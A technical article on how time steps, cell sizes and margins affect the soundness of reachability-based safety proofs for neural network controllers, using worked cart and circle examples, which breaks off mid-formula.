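# How parameter choices affect the soundness of reachability-based verification of neural network controllers

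## Neural network controllers, reachable sets and what a safety certificate claims

Reachability analysis is a family of methods for proving that a physical system can never enter a dangerous state. The analyst writes down equations for the system and a set of possible starting states, and a program computes a set that contains every state the system could reach from them. If the computed set contains no dangerous state, the result is a proof, or safety certificate. Since the late 2010s, researchers have extended these methods to systems controlled by neural networks. Before the run, the analyst chooses how finely the program divides time and the starting states, and how far it pads its results. The verdict depends on these settings. A poor setting usually only makes the proof fail, but some settings let an unsafe controller pass, as happened with a cruise controller that had known crash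 trajectories.

Engineers often use neural networks as controllers for practical reasons. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) studies ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft to turn left or right when another aircraft comes near. The original design looks up its advice in tables of over 2 gigabytes, which are too large for older aircraft computers. A set of 45 small networks approximates the same tables in about 3 megabytes. However, the networks can't be certified in the usual way, because aviation standards start from a full specification of each software component, and for a network engineers mostly have only example data. The paper therefore tries to verify the safety of the aircraft and the networks together.

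### The closed loop

The physical system under control is the plant. A differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u), describes how its state x (positions, speeds, angles) changes under a command u. The plant and the controller together form the closed loop, which runs in a cycle:

1. At time kT, where k counts the cycles, the sensors sample the state x(kT).
2. The network h computes a command from the sample, u = h(x(kT)).
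3. The actuators hold this command constant for one control period, of length T.
4. The plant moves on under the constant command until (k+1)T, when the sensors take the next sample.

The controller does not react between samples. Engineers call step 3 a zero-order hold, and most of the literature models the loop this way, including the tool paper *RINO* (Goubault and Putot, 2022) and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026). Details differ between papers. For example, Clavière and colleagues let a command take effect one period after its sample, because a real computer needs time to evaluate the network. In their ACAS Xu model, the period is one second and the command is one of five turn rates, from 3 degrees per second in one direction to 3 in the other.

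### Reachable sets and the safety question

The reachable set at time t contains every state the closed loop can be in at t after starting in the starting set. The reachable set over a period is the union of these sets over all instants in the period, including those between samples. The unsafe set contains the states that count as failure. The system is safe over a finite time horizon τ if the reachable set over [0, τ] contains no unsafe state. For ACAS Xu, Clavière and colleagues started each encounter with the other aircraft entering a circle of 8,000 feet around the drone, counted any approach to within 500 feet as a collision, and set τ to 20 seconds.

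A safety proof over a finite horizon does not cover what happens afterwards. To prove safety for unlimited time, the analyst needs an invariant, a set that the closed loop never leaves once inside it. If an invariant contains all starting states and no unsafe one, the system is always safe. Clavière and colleagues use a finite horizon but also check that the encounter ends within it. The encounter ends when the other aircraft leaves the circle, so their algorithm returns "safe" only if every computed set has left the circle within the horizon.

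Computing the exact reachable set is rarely possible. For plants with nonlinear dynamics, the safety question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Programs therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and possibly more. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes the standard scheme for a discrete-time system, which is to bound the states reachable from the current set in one step, take the result as the new current set, and repeat.

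### A cart on a track

In a simple example, a cart moves along a straight track, with position x in metres. The controller sets the cart's velocity, so ẋ = u. The track ends at −1, so every x ≤ −1 is unsafe. Instead of a neural network, the controller uses the formula u = −0.5x, and it holds each command for one second. After each second the cart is at x − 0.5x, half its earlier position. From the starting interval [2, 4], the true reachable set is [1, 2] after one second and [0.5, 1] after two.

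Suppose a program now bounds the controller and the cart separately. For x in [2, 4], the command lies in [−2, −1]. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 3] for the position after one second. This interval is too large because it includes impossible combinations, such as a cart at 2 with the command meant for a cart at 4. The proof for the first second still holds, because the computed set contains all the true states and the cart, which moves in a straight line between samples, stays within [0, 4] throughout that second, well clear of −1.

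In the next second, the program starts from [0, 3], bounds the command by [−1.5, 0], and arrives at [−1.5, 3]. This interval overlaps the unsafe set, but the overlap does not show whether the system can reach an unsafe state. Here the system cannot reach the states below −1, but with a different controller it might, and the computed interval would be the same.

Cutting the starting interval into two cells, [2, 3] and [3, 4], makes the proof work. After two seconds the program now obtains [−0.5, 1.75] and [−0.25, 2], and neither reaches −1. The first interval does reach −1 in the third second, so a longer proof needs smaller cells. A better remedy is to keep track of how the command depends on the position. A program that simplifies the formula x − 0.5x before putting in numbers gets the exact answer at every step. It can also show that [0, 4] is an invariant, since halving a number in that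 interval always gives another number in it, and this proves the cart safe for all time. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on faster verification, calls the crude calculation concrete reachability and the one that preserves such dependencies symbolic reachability.

An under-approximation lies inside the true reachable set and may miss part of it, so it can prove a controller unsafe but not safe. Suppose the controller commands u = −1.3x, so that the cart overshoots and a start in [2, 4] ends in [−1.2, −0.6]. An under-approximation of [−1.1, −0.7] contains unsafe states that the cart reaches, which proves the controller unsafe. Goubault and Putot's tool therefore computes an over-approximation to verify safety and an under-approximation to refute it. If the program follows only the starts between 2 and 3, however, it finds [−0.9, −0.6], which misses the unsafe set, and a safety certificate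 based on that result would be false.

### The network alone and the network in the loop

Much of the research on verifying neural networks studies the network in isolation, checking whether all inputs in a given box lead to outputs that meet some condition, for instance whether a slight change to the input leaves the decision unchanged. Such a result does not establish whether a vehicle controlled by the network will crash, because a bad command may do no harm if the controller corrects it at the next sample, and a series of commands that each look reasonable may still end in a collision.

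Checking the closed loop is harder because each period's output, including any looseness in its bounds, becomes the next period's input. Early attempts chained a program for networks to one for differential equations. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), the errors of that combination often compounded rapidly. Specialists call this growth the wrapping effect because each step wraps the true set in a simpler, larger shape.

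Several tools now analyse the control loop as a whole. They differ mainly in the shapes they use to represent reachable sets, such as the zonotope (a many-sided body symmetric about its centre) and the Taylor model (a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error).

- NNV, from Vanderbilt University, follows "star sets" through the network layer by layer and uses CORA for nonlinear plants.
- CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, is a general reachability program that handles networks with polynomial zonotopes, a curved variety of the shape.
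- JuliaReach, written in the Julia language, combines Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes for the network.
- POLAR approximates the network's layers by a mixture of Taylor models and Bernstein polynomials, another way of fitting a polynomial to a function.
- Verisig rewrites a network with smooth (sigmoid) neurons as a set of differential equations and passes these to Flow\*, a reachability program; its successor, Verisig 2.0, sends Taylor models through the network directly.

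Developers of such tools meet every year in a friendly competition, ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five entrants: NNV, CORA, JuliaReach and two newer programs, CROWN-Reach and immrax. *ARCH26* (EasyChair, 2026), the workshop's collection of abstracts, reports that four tools took part in 2026, on 12 benchmarks. The networks remain small. Those in the 2025 benchmarks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, while tools that check a network on its own can handle much larger ones.

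### Sound, complete and the three possible answers

A verification method is sound if every system it certifies as safe is safe as modelled, and complete if it certifies every system that is safe as modelled. A method built on over-approximation can be sound, as the cart illustrates, but it is not complete, since the crude calculation could not show that the cart was safe during its second second. No method can be both sound and complete for nonlinear plants in general, because the problem is undecidable. For safety work, soundness is the property to keep, because an incomplete method only takes extra time and raises false alarms.

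The competition records each result as verified, falsified or unknown. A falsified result should come with a counterexample, which is a specific initial state from which the system violates the requirement. CORA's developers first simulate random runs. If one violates the requirement, they recompute it with guaranteed bounds, because an ordinary simulation has numerical error and can't prove a violation by itself. "Unknown" means the program found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

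One tool can return "unknown" and another "verified" for the same controller without contradiction. For one controller of a double pendulum, CORA returned "unknown" after 4 seconds. CROWN-Reach verified the same controller in 67 seconds with the starting set split into 225 cells, and JuliaReach verified it in 40 minutes with 72 cells. Two tools contradict each other only if one returns "verified" and the other finds a counterexample.

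### What the analyst sets

| Parameter | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | Sets how long a stretch of time the program bounds in one go | A tenth of a control period (Clavière and colleagues) |
| Cell size | Sets how finely the program cuts the starting set (in some methods the whole state space) into separately checked pieces | 198,764 cells (Clavière and colleagues) |
| Order or precision of the set representation | Sets how closely the computed shape can follow the true set | Taylor polynomials of order 5 in time (Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, for JuliaReach) |
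| Limit on the number of sets | Forces the program to merge sets into larger ones when there are too many | At most 5 boxes per start cell (Clavière and colleagues) |
| Margin | Enlarges or shrinks a set by a fixed distance before the check | A tolerance ε on each bound (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Time horizon | Sets how far into the future the check extends | 20 seconds (Clavière and colleagues) |

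The table omits the control period because it is a property of the machine, so changing it would mean analysing a different machine. The time step is a setting of the calculation, and several time steps usually fit into one control period. Goubault and Putot found that shorter time steps did not necessarily tighten their results, because the program then has to approximate the shape of the set more often.

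A computed range needs a margin when its bounds may err in either direction. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, define a range whose ends may each lie up to ε above or below the true minimum and maximum. If the lower end is above the true minimum, the range omits states that the system can reach. Widening the range by ε at both ends ensures that it includes them.

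The ACAS Xu study used the values in the table and split failed cells again, up to twice. The analysis took about 12 days and proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. It is unknown whether any of the remaining 9.7% lead to a collision.

### Three causes of a false certificate

A false certificate is a "safe" verdict on a system that has a counterexample. It can arise in three ways, and the remedies differ.

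The analyst may have encoded the question in a way that leaves out cases, which is how parameters do most of their harm. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for computing the reachable states only at separate instants, so that it could miss a collision between two of them. The 2025 competition includes a similar case, VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot once a second to climb or descend. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose in response, but some tools cannot follow all the choices, so the organisers allowed them to fix one, either the middle value or the worst. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, all four tools that tried the middle value verified the system. With the worst value, CORA, CROWN-Reach and NNV each found a violation. The organisers label the two variants openly, so nobody was misled, but a reader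 who took the middle-value result as an answer to the full requirement would hold a false certificate.

The model may also differ from the real system. immrax cannot represent the zero-order hold, so its developers let the network react continuously instead. On a single pendulum, the other four tools verified the controller, while immrax's developers showed a run that fails to reach the required range of angles in time. Both results can be right because they apply to different control loops, but an engineer who relied on the other four certificates to build the continuous version would have an unsafe pendulum. (Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report a second such conflict, on a benchmark called attitude control, but immrax is listed as falsifying the benchmark in their results table and as verifying it in the accompanying text.) The model in the ACAS Xu study is also simplified. The other aircraft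 never turns, both aircraft fly at the same altitude and constant speed, and the drone responds instantly to a new command. The 90.3% figure holds under those assumptions.

Finally, the tool may have a bug or a rounding error. Soundness proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. If the machine rounds a bound inwards, the bound may no longer contain the true set, so careful programs round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Most tools are also built from other people's software. Clavière and colleagues prove that their procedure is sound if the component that bounds the plant and the component that bounds the network are both sound, and their implementation takes both from existing programs. A fault in either could make the certificate wrong, whatever time step or cell size the analyst chose.

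## Theory: which approximations keep a proof valid, and what margins do

Reachability programs analyse approximations of the closed loop. They cover the starting states with boxes, enclose the network's outputs in intervals, bound the plant's motion and describe the unsafe set by a few inequalities. A "safe" verdict about these approximations also holds for the system as modelled if each of the four sets contains the one it replaces, but it can be false if any of them leaves something out.

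### The rule of direction

X₀ is the starting set and U is the unsafe set. N(x) is the set of commands the controller may give in state x, and F(x, u) is the set of motions the plant may follow during one control period under command u. For an ordinary network, N(x) contains the single command h(x). A run starts in X₀ and alternates between a command from N and a motion from F. The system is safe if no run reaches U.

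If we enlarge the four sets to X₀′, N′, F′ and U′, and no run of the enlarged model touches U′, then the original system is safe. Every run of the original system starts in X₀′, and its commands lie in N′ and its motions in F′, so it is also a run of the enlarged model and does not touch U′. Since U′ contains U, the run does not touch U either.

The argument fails if any one of the sets is too small, because the model then omits some real run or unsafe state, and that omission may hide the only crash. The cart with the faulty controller u = −1.3x shows this for each set. Starting from [2, 4], it ends the first second in [−1.2, −0.6], so from some starting positions it runs off the track, which ends at −1.

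| Set | If the program enlarges it | If the program shrinks it | How the faulty cart could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | "Safe" stays valid; starts that never occur may cause false alarms | A crash from an omitted start goes unseen | The program uses [2, 3] instead of [2, 4] |
| Network outputs | "Safe" stays valid; commands that the network never gives may cause false alarms | The command that causes the crash may be missing | The program uses −1.2x instead of −1.3x and allows for no error |
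| Plant's motion | "Safe" stays valid; motions that never happen may cause false alarms | The motion that ends in a crash may be missing | The program looks only every two seconds, when the cart is back in [0.18, 0.36] |
| Unsafe set | "Safe" stays valid; harmless states count as failures | A real failure counts as harmless | The program puts the end of the track at −1.5 |

*Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) proves a version of the rule in logic for hybrid systems, which switch between several modes of continuous motion, as an aircraft does when it changes from a left turn to a right turn. The paper describes such a system by formulas and loosens every inequality by a tolerance δ, so that t ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ −δ. Every trajectory that satisfies the original formulas also satisfies the looser ones, which may also allow others.

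The usual definition of reachability can itself omit states, because it collects only those that a system reaches in a finite number of transitions. Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues (2017), in *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, point out that a hybrid system can also reach other states in finite time. An idealised bouncing ball, for example, makes infinitely many ever-shorter bounces within a few seconds and then lies still, but no finite number of bounces brings it to rest. They propose a definition that always gives a superset of the reachable states.

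A set that is too small doesn't always produce a false certificate, because looseness elsewhere in the calculation may compensate for it. Making the calculation more precise can then produce a false certificate. Suppose the program uses −1.2x for the faulty cart but bounds the position and the command separately. It obtains [−2.8, 1.6] after one second, and the proof fails, as it should. If a developer then makes the program track how the command depends on the position, the result becomes [−0.8, −0.4] and the program wrongly certifies the faulty cart.

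Goal sets follow the opposite rule. To prove that a robot reaches a target region, a verifier may shrink the region but not enlarge it, because a run could end in the added part without reaching the actual target.

### Margins that make a proof stricter

A margin can compensate for the error in the program's wrong formula for the cart. On [2, 4], the formulas −1.2x and −1.3x differ by at most 0.4, so widening each command by 0.4 in both directions is enough to cover the error. The program then obtains the interval [−1.2, 0] for the cart after one second, which overlaps the unsafe set, and it no longer certifies the cart.

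Margins do the same job in proofs that don't compute reachable sets. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state, low where the system starts and high where it is unsafe. If B can't rise fast enough along any trajectory to get from the low values to the high ones, the system is safe. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, require B ≤ 0 on the starting set, B > 0 on the unsafe set, and, over a time horizon τ,

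dB/dt < (lowest value of B on the unsafe set − highest value of B on the starting set) / τ.

They train a neural network to serve as B, using trajectories recorded at separate instants. Such a recording gives only the average slope of B between two neighbouring samples, and B may rise faster than that somewhere in between. They therefore require the average slopes to stay below the limit by an extra amount

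d = t̄ · M_f · (M_B · L_f + M_f · L_B).

Here t̄ is the longest gap between samples, M_f is the highest speed of the state and M_B is the steepest gradient of B. L_f and L_B bound how quickly the plant's equations and the gradient of B change with the state. Since dB/dt is the product of the gradient and the plant's equations, the bracket bounds how much dB/dt can change per unit of distance. The state travels at most t̄ · M_f between samples, so dB/dt can exceed the average slope by at most d. With a top speed of 2, a bracket of 0.5 and samples every 0.1 seconds, d is 0.1, and sampling twice as often halves it.

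This margin covers the time between samples but not unrecorded trajectories, for which the guarantee is only probabilistic. In a test on a simple jet engine model, Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories and found, with 99% confidence, that at most about 1.5% of new trajectories would break the certificate's conditions. An older method gives a guarantee for all trajectories at the same confidence, but it needed 257,149 pairs of states and about 14 times the computing time. The margin d also depends on constants that Rickard and colleagues estimate, and underestimating them makes it too small.

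The proof and the main algorithm require the training loss to fall below −d, where d is the margin, but one sentence on when to stop training compares the loss with d. Although this is probably a misprint, a programmer who followed it literally would give the margin the wrong sign, which would loosen the condition instead of tightening it.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use margins to carry a proof from discrete to continuous time. They study teams of robots and lines of vehicles, and their barrier function h is zero or positive on safe states, the reverse of the convention for B. Tools that verify neural networks work in discrete time. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the plant's motion over a short time T by a straight step and its equations by a learned network. For each robot, the verifier has to prove

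(h(x̂) − h(x)) / T ≥ μ·h(x) + e, where e = ½ · T · (L_h · L_x + L′_h) · M_x + L_h · ε̂.

In this condition, x̂ is the predicted next state and μ·h(x) is a weighted sum of the barrier values of the robots. The margin e has three parts:

- The straight step misses the true next state by up to ½ · L_x · M_x · T², where M_x is the top speed and L_x bounds how quickly the motion changes with the state. This error can shift h by up to L_h times as much.
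- The average rate of change of h over the step differs from its rate at the start of the step. The term with L′_h, which bounds how quickly that rate varies with the state, covers the difference.
- The learned network differs from the true equations by up to ε̂.

If the discrete condition holds with this margin, then dh/dt ≥ μ·h holds for the real plant in continuous time, which keeps the robots in the safe set. A second function, V, must decrease as the robots approach their goals. Its condition is an upper bound, so Zhou and colleagues subtract the margin instead of adding it.

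The margin in the proof may be too small for two reasons. First, the proof uses ε̂ as a bound on the error at every state, but ε̂ is only the largest error measured at the points of a grid, and the error may be larger between them. Bounding how fast the error can grow with distance, and adding the possible growth between grid points to ε̂, would close this gap. Second, the formula for e uses the top speed of a single robot, while the proof in the appendix gives the combined speed of the robot and its neighbours. For a robot with three equally fast neighbours, the combined speed is twice as high, so the part of the margin that covers the time step would have to be twice as large. The certificate also assumes a controller that reacts continuously, so it does not cover a zero-order hold.

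### Margins that leave states out

A margin can also remove states from the check. Suppose the analyst trims 0.7 metres from each end of the faulty cart's starting interval. The remaining starts, [2.7, 3.3], lead to [−0.99, −0.81], and the program returns "safe". This result is correct for the trimmed interval, but carts that start above about 3.33 still leave the track.

Analysts are tempted to trim the edges of the starting set because failed checks collect there and look like artefacts of the method. Some are artefacts, since an over-approximation tends to cross a limit near the edges of a set. But the most dangerous starts are often at the edge too, because that is where a vehicle is fastest or closest to an obstacle. An analyst who trims the set can still report an honest result by stating the trimmed set as the starting set, or by checking the removed strip separately with smaller cells.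 A margin is one of the three parameters in the cruise-control experiment described later.

### Proof by invariant

A proof by invariant replaces the step-by-step calculation with a single check. The program takes a candidate set I that contains every starting state and no unsafe state. It then checks that from any state in I, the system avoids the unsafe states for one period and ends the period in I. If both hold, the next period also begins in I, so the system stays safe in every period.

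The repetition works only if the set at the end of the step is contained in the set at the beginning. Suppose the program starts from a smaller set J inside I and shows that one step from J ends in I. The next state may then lie in the part of I outside J, which the program has not checked.

For example, suppose the cart's controller has the wrong sign, u = 0.2x, so the cart's distance from the centre grows by a factor of 1.2 each second. Take I = [−0.9, 0.9] and J = [−0.75, 0.75]. One step from J ends exactly in I, so the faulty check succeeds. But a cart that starts at −0.7 moves to −0.84 and then to −1.008, which is off the track. The check proves only that a cart starting in J is safe for one second. Both correct checks fail, because one step from I ends in [−1.08, 1.08], which extends beyond I, and one step from J can end outside J.

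Swapping the two sets gives a stricter test, in which one step from I must end in J. The working controller u = −0.5x passes because it takes [−0.9, 0.9] to [−0.45, 0.45]. This test leaves room for errors in the calculation because the step must end in the smaller set. The original test starts from the smaller set, so it leaves the rest of I unchecked.

Zhou and colleagues use the set where h ≥ 0 as their invariant. With a single robot, the condition dh/dt ≥ μh keeps h at or above h(0)·e^(μt), so h can't become negative if it starts at zero or above. The condition matters most at the edge of the set, where h is zero and must not fall. If an analyst left out a strip along the edge, the proof would no longer cover the states it depends on.

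A program can also find an invariant while it computes the reachable states. The tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Maler, 2014) describes a reachability algorithm for unlimited time that stops when all newly computed states already belong to the states found so far. It may never stop. For example, the cart with u = −0.5x gets closer to 0 every second, so every interval contains new positions. If the program enlarges one of these intervals so that it begins at 0, the next interval adds nothing new and the proof is complete. Enlarging a set can help a proof succeed, as long as the added states include no unsafe state and don't lead to one.

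### What a finer calculation can settle

If a sound program fails to prove a system safe, the analyst can try smaller cells or shorter steps, but no method of refinement succeeds for every hybrid system. The proof uses piecewise affine maps, which divide the state space into regions and apply one linear rule, x := Ax + b, in each. Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, recall that for every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is such a map that reaches the origin exactly when the machine accepts its input. A program that could decide reachability for all these maps could therefore decide whether any Turing machine accepts its input, which is impossible. Networks of ReLU neurons, the most common kind, also compute piecewise affine functions, so there is no reason to expect neural controllers to be easier to verify.

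The construction is fragile because it stores the computer's memory in the exact digits of a few numbers, which the slightest disturbance corrupts. Researchers therefore asked whether the problem disappears for systems that tolerate some noise. In *Analysis of hybrid systems*, Fränzle (1999) developed a method for proving safety that fails only if the system's safety depends on the complete absence of noise. Consider a cart that starts at 0 and halves its distance to the end of the track every second. It never reaches the end, so it is safe, but a push of one millimetre per second takes it past the end after nine seconds. Fränzle regards such cases as being of no practical interest, since real systems always have some noise.

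Asarin and Bouajjani allow each step to miss its target by up to ε and call a system robust if arbitrarily small errors of this kind do not change what it can reach. They prove that reachability is decidable for robust systems. The procedure searches both for a run that reaches the state in question and for a proof that the system can't reach it even with some small noise. For a robust system, one of the two searches eventually succeeds.

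Suppose the program cuts a bounded state space into cells that fit the starting set exactly, and links one cell to another whenever some state in the first moves into the second in one step. A chain of linked cells may not match any real run, because the state that enters a cell need not be the one that leaves it. But these two states are at most one cell width apart, so the chain matches a run with noise of at most that size. If the system is safe under noise of size ε and the cells are narrower than ε, then no chain from the starting set leads to an unsafe state, and the proof succeeds.

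The analyst usually doesn't know ε in advance, so can't tell how fine the cells must be. Adding noise doesn't remove the difficulty either, because Asarin and Bouajjani show that reachability under arbitrarily small noise is also undecidable in general. Henzinger and Raskin (2000), in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, use a different definition of robustness, which counts a state as reachable only if a whole bundle of neighbouring trajectories leads to it. They prove that reachability stays undecidable under this definition, even for rectangular automata, a simple class of hybrid systems in which each variable's rate of change lies in a fixed interval. Their definition would also be a poor basis for safety certificates, because it doesn't count an unsafe state as reachable if the system reaches it only along an isolated trajectory.

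### Which answer is approximate

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, avoid undecidability by fixing a tolerance δ > 0. Their algorithm takes a mathematical statement in which every variable has a bounded range. It always stops and reports either that the statement is true or that a version stricter by δ is false. For example, the stricter version of "some x in the range is greater than 0" is "some x in the range is greater than δ". When both answers are correct, the algorithm may return either. Removing either the tolerance or the bounded ranges would make the problem undecidable again.

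If the statement is "the system is safe", the answer "true" is exact, whatever the value of δ. The other answer is approximate. It shows only that some change of size δ would make the system unsafe, so the system itself may still be safe.

On the cart's track, suppose δ is 0.01 and applies only to the end of the track, so the stricter requirement is to stay above −0.99. If the cart's lowest position is −0.9, the algorithm must return "safe". If it is −1.2, the algorithm must return the approximate answer. At −0.995 either answer is allowed, because the cart is safe but fails the stricter requirement. A smaller δ narrows the range where either answer is allowed, but usually takes more computing time. Shmarov and Zuliani (2014) also apply δ only to the unsafe region in *ProbReach*, a tool that bounds the probability of reaching that region. They accept the resulting false alarms because enlarging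 the region makes the problem decidable for almost any hybrid system.

In the 2014 paper, Gao and colleagues build a tool, dReach, on this theory. It returns either "safe" or "δ-unsafe". A "safe" result is exact, but only for a limited time and number of mode changes. They argue that engineers should treat a δ-unsafe system as unsafe if δ is reasonable, because every real system is subject to small disturbances. This is sensible design advice, but a δ-unsafe result is not a counterexample.

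A proof can still cover all time despite the limits on time, because checking an invariant takes only one step. For the cart with u = −0.5x, one step takes the interval [−0.5, 4] to [−0.25, 2]. The new interval is at least 0.25 away from both ends of the original, so the algorithm must confirm the invariant for any δ below 0.25. The interval [0, 4] is also an invariant, but a cart at 0 stays exactly on its edge, so the stricter condition fails there and the algorithm may fail to confirm it.

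The guarantee also depends on which statement the analyst tests. The algorithm has a mirror version, which returns either that a statement is false or that a version looser by δ is true. dReach applies this version to the statement "the system reaches an unsafe state", so a result of "false" is an exact proof of safety. If an analyst tested "the system is safe" instead, the favourable result would show only that the system satisfies a requirement looser by δ. With δ = 0.01, a cart that runs half a centimetre past the end of the track could then pass.

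## Theory: time steps and state cells

A program that computes reachable sets only at separate times proves nothing about what happens between them. In *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices*, Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues (2018) distinguish two versions of the problem. In the dense-time version, the computed sets must cover every trajectory at all times, while in the discrete-time version they must do so only at the sampled times. Both versions use the same recurrence, which multiplies the current set by a matrix and adds the effect of the inputs. The main difference is that the dense-time version first enlarges the starting set. The outputs look similar, but only the dense-time output supports a safety claim about a plant that moves continuously.

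### Covering the time between samples

Suppose a point starts at (1, 0) and moves around a circle of radius 1, so that it is at (cos t, −sin t) at time t. The safety requirement limits x − y, which equals cos t + sin t. This value rises from 1 at t = 0 to its maximum of 1.414 at t = π/4 and returns to 1 at t = π/2.

Suppose the limit is 1.2 and the program takes a single time step of π/2. Both samples give 1, and so does every point on the chord, the straight line between them. The program returns "safe", although the point is over the limit from t = 0.23 to t = 1.34, more than two thirds of the step.

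The standard cure is to join the two sets and then enlarge the result. The program forms the convex hull, which is the smallest set without dents or holes that contains both, and pushes its boundary outwards by a bound on how far a trajectory can bend away from its chord. If the second derivative is at most M in size, the deviation over a step of length d is at most

M·d²/8.

The worst case is a parabola with constant second derivative M. At time s into the step, its distance from the chord is M·s·(d − s)/2, which is largest halfway through the step. Both ends of every trajectory's chord lie in the hull, so the whole chord does too, and the enlarged hull therefore contains the whole trajectory.

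In the circle example, the second derivative of x − y is −(x − y), so M is 1.414. With d = π/2, the enlargement is 0.436, so the program reports a maximum of 1.436 and no longer certifies the limit of 1.2. With d = π/4, the enlargement falls to 0.109, but the reported maximum rises to 1.523 because one sample is now exactly at the peak and the program adds the enlargement to it. With d = 0.1, the reported maximum is 1.416.

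All three results are sound because they exceed the true maximum, but they don't improve steadily as the step shrinks. The program would certify a limit of 1.5 with the longest step and fail to certify it with half that step. This failure doesn't mean the first proof was wrong.

Shortening the time step can't replace the enlargement. One approach Maler lists is to make the steps so short that successive sets overlap and the part they miss becomes negligible. For the circle with d = 0.1 and no enlargement, the highest sample is 1.41406 and the true maximum is 1.41421, so the program would certify a limit of 1.4141 even though the point exceeds it. An error this small rarely matters in practice, but it means the result isn't a proof.

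The enlargement's soundness also depends on M, which must bound the acceleration at every state the trajectory passes through during the step. Those states aren't known in advance, and the acceleration may be higher between two samples than at either one.

Time steps have to end wherever the controller takes a new sample, because the command jumps there and no finite M covers a step that crosses the jump. The faulty cart with u = −1.3x has constant velocity within each second, so an analyst might set M to 0. A program that took a single two-second step from 4 would then join 4 to 0.36 without enlarging the result, and would miss the cart's position after one second, −1.2, which is off the track.

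### Methods of conservative time discretisation

For a linear plant, ẋ = Ax, the program needs to enlarge the set only once. Over a step of length δ, the exact motion multiplies each state by the matrix e^(Aδ). The program encloses all states reached during the first step in a set Ω₀, then multiplies Ω₀ by this matrix repeatedly to get a set for each later step. Computing a suitable Ω₀ is called conservative time discretisation. Forets and Schilling (2021) compared six methods and found that the first-order ones, which start from a straight-line approximation of the motion, are generally less precise.

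The methods differ in how they choose the enlargement:

- **Error ball.** The program takes the set at the end of the step and surrounds it with a margin as wide as the farthest distance a state can travel during the step. Maler points out that this also works for nonlinear plants. However, halving the step only halves the margin, whereas it quarters M·d²/8.
- **Enlarged hull.** The program enlarges the convex hull equally on all sides, as in the circle example.
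- **Forward method.** The program enlarges only the later of the two sets before joining them, so the margin fades towards the start of the step. The enlargement is a box whose sides depend on the acceleration in each coordinate. Bogomolov and colleagues use this method, as do Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, who also let the safety property decide the length of each step.
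- **Forward-backward method.** The program computes one error bound forwards from the start of the step and another backwards from its end, and keeps only what both allow. SpaceEx, a widely used tool for linear systems, works this way.

The table applies these ideas to the circle. Its fourth row uses the parabola M·s·(d − s)/2 itself as the margin. This margin is zero at both samples, so it resembles the forward-backward method.

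| Reported maximum of x − y (true value 1.4142) | d = π/2 | d = π/4 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chord only (not sound) | 1.0000 | 1.4142 | 1.4141 |
| Error ball, speed times step | 3.2214 | 2.5249 | 1.5555 |
| Enlarged hull, M·d²/8 | 1.4362 | 1.5233 | 1.4158 |
| Margin that fades towards both samples | 1.4362 | 1.4145 | 1.4142 |
| Forward method | 3.2397 | 1.8221 | 1.4211 |

The forward method is of little use here with a long step, but with d = 0.1 its result is within 0.01 of the exact one. It is looser than the enlarged hull partly because it has to work for any matrix A.

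*Approximate Computation of Reach Sets in Hybrid Systems*, by Ravi and Shyamasundar, contains another example in which a more general formula gives a looser bound. A line segment whose points lie between 1 and 1.414 from the centre rotates through an angle of π/6. The outermost point strays up to 0.0482 from its chord, and M·d²/8 gives 0.0485. A general formula from earlier work, which uses only the size of the matrix and of the starting set, gives 0.087 because it allows for states that move outwards during the step, which never happens in a rotation.

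Ravi and Shyamasundar also propose their own method, which tilts the faces of the enclosing polygon. On this example, the first version of their polygon extends to 4.86, although no true state is farther out than 1.414. They recommend intersecting their polygon with the enlarged hull. The intersection is sound because both sets contain all the true states, and it is smaller than either set.

### Why more steps can mean a larger set

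A program that simplifies its sets after every step loses some precision each time. Suppose the starting set is an upright square, 0.2 wide, centered at the point (1, 0) on the circle, and the program encloses each new set in an upright box. A rotation tilts the square, so the box around it has to be larger, and the next step rotates that larger box. Each step of length d multiplies the width by cos d + sin d.

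After a quarter turn, the true set is again an upright square 0.2 wide. One step of π/2 gives exactly this square. Two steps give a box twice as wide, ten steps one 3.8 times as wide, and a hundred steps one 4.7 times as wide. As the steps get shorter, the factor approaches e^(π/2), or about 4.81, and over a full turn it approaches about 535. This growth is called the wrapping effect. It leaves the result sound but can make a proof fail.

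Shortening the step therefore reduces each enlargement but adds wrapping, which is why Goubault and Putot's results did not always tighten.

Rieger and Wawryk (2023), in *Towards optimal space-time discretization for reachable sets of nonlinear control systems*, give a formula that contains both effects. They use Euler's method, which moves each state in a straight line for one step, and then replace the result by the nearest points of a grid. With steps of equal length h, grid spacing ρ, top speed P, time horizon T and a constant L that bounds how quickly the motion changes with the state, the distance between the computed and the true set is at most

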